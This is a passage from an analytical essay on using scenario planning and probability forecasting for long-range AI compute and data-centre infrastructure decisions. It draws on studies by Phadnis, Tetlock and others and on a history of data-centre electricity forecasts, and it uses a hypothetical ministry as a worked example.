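The study closest to compute planning is by Phadnis and colleagues, who worked with experts on real decisions about American roads, ports and railways over a 30-year horizon. They held three one-day workshops, using scenarios built from two axes. Each expert judged the investments a few days before the workshop, again after working through one scenario, and a third time after seeing how the investments fared in all the scenarios.

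At a state transport department, experts changed 55% of their judgements by the end of the day, and at an ocean port they changed 69%. Overall confidence hardly changed, going from 81.1% to 81.4% at the port.

When port experts revised their judgement of an investment after a single scenario, they became more favourable 47% of the time overall, but 63% of the time if the investment had looked useful in that scenario. An official who read only the orbital build-out scenario would probably become more favourable to satellites, so a ministry should make sure that everyone who advises on the decision works through all the scenarios. It should also expect little change from people who are already certain, since the port experts who were certain changed only 36% of their judgements, compared with 71% for the whole group.

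In the third workshop, 27 experts at a federal agency chose how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure. Recommendations to commit to specific projects, the least flexible strategy, fell from 65% to 50% of the total, while recommendations for the two most flexible strategies rose from 20% to 34%.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how much is lost by staying flexible. For the invented country, even a small loss from delay could make renting abroad better on average than staging. A day of scenario planning might push officials towards staging even when they ought to build at once. The workshops also had no control group, and the questionnaire told experts which strategies were more flexible, so some may have chosen the answer they thought was wanted.

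### When imagining futures makes forecasts worse

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock reports a more serious problem in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked experts to imagine ways in which Canada might break up or Japan's economy might develop. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%, according to Econlib (2006). The experts had also raised their probabilities for events that never happened, so their forecasts became less accurate.

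The experts found each story easier to believe as they added detail, but they did not lower the probabilities they gave to the other outcomes. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment* reports that the effect was larger for specialists than for other people, and larger for stories of change than for stories in which things stayed the same. It was also larger for open-minded experts, who are normally the better forecasters. For compute, the people most susceptible to this effect would be open-minded space engineers, whom a ministry would invite to discuss orbital data centres.

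Suppose the probabilities they gave the invented ministry added up to 158%, including 40% for orbital build-out. Dividing each by 1.58 would bring the total to 100% and lower orbital build-out to about 25%. But this assumes that every scenario's probability was inflated by the same proportion, and the vivid scenarios were probably inflated more.

Training can help forecasters. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to consider more futures without overpredicting change or giving probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Probability training taught others to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates.

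The researchers scored forecasts by their squared errors, from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). On a yes-or-no question, always answering 50% scores 0.5. Across the first year's 85 questions, people with scenario training did better than those with none, and people with probability training did better still. Among forecasters working alone, scores in the first week of a question averaged 0.44 with no training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training.

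The gains from 45 minutes of probability training were small, and the forecasting questions stayed open for only about three months on average, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts for 2035. Still, the training costs far less than a scenario workshop, and a ministry could easily provide it first.

### Why a detailed story feels likely

The chance that two things both happen can't be greater than the chance of either one. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this the conjunction rule and explain that people's intuitive judgments often violate it. In a foreign policy example from Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), *A Better Crystal Ball*, people may think a war with China that starts with a clash in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause. Specifying the clash makes the story more convincing because it gives a reason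 for the war, but it also excludes every war that starts in another way.

An orbital build-out by 2035 might need five things to happen:

1. SpaceX routinely reuses both halves of Starship.
2. Launches cost $100 per kilogram or less.
3. Companies mass-produce AI satellites cheaply.
4. Few enough chips and satellites fail.
5. Developers on Earth still face long waits for power.

Suppose a scenario depends on five events, each with a 70% chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Someone who heard the scenario told well could easily have guessed 60%.

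These steps aren't independent, though. A company that reuses its rockets routinely will probably also launch cheaply, and cheap launches give satellite makers a reason to build factories. If steps two to four each have a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, and the wait for power stays at 70%, the chance of the whole story is 0.7 × 0.9³ × 0.7, or about 36%. A planner should therefore estimate the chance of each step given the ones before it. That figure covers only this story. Much new compute could also reach orbit because governments paid extra for security, so the chance of the outcome is at least as high as the chance of any one route to it.

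A future in which current conditions continue also requires several things to be true at once, although it doesn't feel that way. Launch prices must stay near $1,500 per kilogram, American grid queues must stay as long as they are, the US government must keep its current export rules, governments must not fight over jurisdiction in orbit, and demand must grow steadily. If each has a 70% chance, this future is no more likely than the first version of the orbital story. LeCompte notes that experts tend to overpredict change, so 90% each might be fairer, which would make this future 59% likely.

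But these conditions have to hold for years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, note that people often underestimate how quickly risk adds up over time. If something has a chance *f* of happening in any one year, its chance of happening at least once in *T* years is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ

If a condition has a 5% chance of breaking each year, it has a 37% chance of breaking between the start of 2027 and the end of 2035. The chance that all five independent conditions survive those nine years is about 10%. "No change" may therefore be the most likely single future and still be very unlikely.

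Schoemaker once suggested that scenarios work by exploiting this weakness, because a convincing story about an extreme outcome makes people widen their ranges. Derbyshire and colleagues failed to reproduce the effect in their own experiment. Schoemaker objected to how they had described the evidence, and they agreed that he had not tested the explanation directly. It is still unclear why scenarios change people's judgements.

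### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Derbyshire and colleagues make a good case against assigning probabilities to scenarios. They argue that a probability is legitimate only if someone can list every possible outcome, as with a throw of dice. Planners can't do this, because people and institutions change their behaviour and create new possibilities. A planner in 2015 who divided 100% among likely locations for AI compute would probably have left out orbit. Officials may also stop preparing for a future once they see it has a low probability.

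One argument for attaching probabilities to scenarios is that people who spend money already treat some futures as more likely than others. A ministry that builds all its power lines now is acting as if a slump in demand were unlikely, and its critics can't challenge that belief unless somebody states it as a probability. Scenarios without probabilities may also fail to prompt action. Lawfare describes Urban Outbreak 19, a war game about a respiratory epidemic spreading through cities, held at the US Naval War College in September 2019, a few months before the coronavirus pandemic. The game identified important decisions but produced no probabilities that officials could act on.

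Scenario planners often say that they ask what is plausible, not what is probable, but participants may not notice the difference. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025), a controlled experiment, people chose extreme outcomes for the uncertainties in a simulated exercise. They gave similar values when asked for "probable" or "plausible" outcomes, and more extreme values only when asked for "surprising" ones. A group that asks for plausible launch prices may therefore get a forecast with no stated probability. It would do better to ask for surprising prices when building scenarios, and to ask for probabilities separately.

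It is uncertain how far ahead those probabilities are useful. Scoblic and Tetlock write that even the best forecasters do little better than guessing three to five years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues later found some exceptions among forecasts experts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists were better than other forecasters at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time, so the study mainly shows that long-range forecasting isn't always hopeless. Countries that might build a bomb show signs of it for years, as do companies that might build a large launch industry, whereas export rules can change in three days.

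Whole scenarios are also poor subjects for forecasts because a small set can omit other plausible outcomes. The invented ministry divided 100% among its five scenarios, which left no probability for the other 85 combinations that had passed the consistency checks. Its calculation was still useful for finding thresholds, because officials can often agree that a probability is above a certain level without agreeing on the exact figure. They need precisely defined events to estimate exact probabilities.

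### The record on data-centre electricity

Forecasts of how much electricity computers will use can be far off. In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity and that the digital economy could use half of the supply within a decade. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory then found that all the country's office and network equipment used about 2%.

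Later forecasters were more careful, but their estimates were still too high. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency warned that American data centres could use more than 100 TWh in 2011. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, estimated that they used about 2% of the country's electricity in 2010, or roughly 75 TWh. In 2015 Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler published a central estimate that the world's data centres would use roughly 3,000 TWh in 2030.

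These forecasters underestimated how much more efficient computing would become. Eric Masanet and colleagues later calculated that data centres worldwide did more than six times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010 while using only about 6% more electricity. By then, forecasters had begun to expect flat demand. In 2016 the Berkeley laboratory projected that American data centres would use about 73 TWh in 2020. The laboratory later estimated that they had passed that level by 2018 and reached 176 TWh in 2023.

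| Year of prediction | Prediction | What happened, or the current estimate | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Digital economy takes half of US electricity within a decade | Data centres used about 2% in 2010; other computers added far too little to reach half | Far too high |
| 2007 | US data centres use over 100 TWh in 2011 | About 75 TWh in 2010 | Too high |
| 2015 | Data centres worldwide use about 3,000 TWh in 2030 | The IEA now projects 950 TWh | Probably about three times too high |
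| 2016 | US data centres use about 73 TWh in 2020 | 76 TWh by 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023 | Too low |

The errors went in both directions, so a planner can't correct for them by always cutting or raising a forecast. The forecasts all extended a recent trend shortly before it changed, which is a reason for caution about the IEA's figure for 2030. For a plan that runs to 2035, testing half and double the expected demand would be a modest precaution. For Japan, that means testing 10 GW and 40 GW as well as 20 GW.

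### Scenarios for questions, forecasts for answers

Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining scenario planning with forecasting. Planners write scenarios for the distant future, then look for events in the next few years that would be more likely on the way to one scenario than another. Forecasters estimate the chances of those events and update their estimates over time.

Each question must be clear enough that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will orbital compute succeed?" fails this test. Scoblic and Tetlock's example questions for a scenario in which China dominates the world by 2050 include whether China would control the island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020 and whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. Taiwan kept the island and China's economy grew by about 5%, so both answers were evidence against the scenario decades before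 2050.

For AI compute, a ministry could start with questions like these:

| Question | "Yes" makes this scenario more likely |
|---|---|
| Will SpaceX fly the same Starship upper stage to orbit at least five times by the end of 2028? | Orbital build-out |
| Will Virginia pass a law pausing approvals of new data centres by the end of 2027? | Dispersal abroad |
| Will Huawei deliver more than 100,000 AI chips to buyers outside China in 2028? | Separate blocs |
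| Will the five largest American owners of AI compute spend less on capital projects in 2028 than in 2027? | Demand shortfall |

The best questions are those whose answers would most change the ministry's mind. Suppose officials put the chance of an orbital build-out at 20%. They give SpaceX a 90% chance of meeting the Starship target if a build-out is coming and a 40% chance if it isn't, which makes the overall chance of success 50% (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4). If SpaceX met the target, their estimate of a build-out would nearly double to 36% (0.18 ÷ 0.50). If it missed, the estimate would fall to a fifth of its original value, or 4% (0.02 ÷ 0.50), so the ministry would learn more from a failure.

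A less useful question is whether regulators will license another orbital data centre company by the end of 2028. If officials put the chance of this at 95% when a build-out is coming and 90% when it isn't, a "yes" raises their estimate of a build-out only from 20% to 21%, so it should hardly affect the plan, even though the news would attract attention.

A change in a forecast can also serve as an early warning. If forecasters raised the chance of the Starship target from 50% to 70%, the ministry could immediately raise its estimate of a build-out from 20% to about 26%. Adding more questions about rockets would help little, because the forecasts would mostly rise and fall together. Scoblic and Tetlock therefore recommend a varied set of questions.

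Manifold traders give a 50% chance that at least 10 GW of compute will be in orbit by the end of 2035, while ABI Research forecasts 1.5 GW. These forecasts are less useful as signposts because they can't be checked until long after the decisions are made. A ministry could ask the same traders and analysts for forecasts about 2028 and see who was right while there was still time to act.

RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus have turned the idea into a procedure. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman break each scenario into its drivers and then into observable signals, write forecasting questions about the signals, and keep the questions whose answers would be most useful for the decision. They use the forecasts to update the scenarios and brief policymakers in time for the regular planning cycle. If an answer is surprising, they reconsider the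 scenarios.

Combining scenarios with forecasts is sensible, but its supporters have better evidence for the forecasting than for the combination. Tetlock's best forecasters did well on questions about the near future. Scoblic and Tetlock do not report a trial in which officials who used both methods made better long-range decisions than officials who used only one.

### If AI progress is very fast

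Some people would object that scenario planning is pointless because AI is advancing too quickly. If AI systems soon do most research and engineering, they could design better chips, power stations and rockets, and robots could build them. A ten-year wait for electricity might shrink to one year. Scenarios for 2035 written in 2026 would then be of little use, like a 1999 forecast of internet power use.

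That could well happen, but ministries still have to make long-range decisions. A government that approves a transmission line in 2027 is assuming several decades of demand, whether or not it writes scenarios. Some delays also have little to do with engineering. Better AI won't end local opposition to data centres in Virginia or bring forward a radio conference that meets every four years.

The invented ministry could also test its options against fast progress by adding a sixth scenario in which AI transforms the economy by 2030. If the three options did equally well in that scenario, their ranking wouldn't change. If compute at home became far more valuable, officials might give home sites 9 points, staging 6 and access abroad 2. Before any deduction for delay, staging's largest regret would rise from 2 to 3 and would still be the lowest, but the case for building at home would be stronger.

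The objection does count against fixed dates. A trigger that requires two years of slow growth in electricity use would come much too late if AI transformed the economy in three years. Officials could review their forecasts every few months and ask what they would do if the conditions each scenario describes for 2035 arrived in 2030. They may find that they should already have started on a power line that takes eight years to permit and build.
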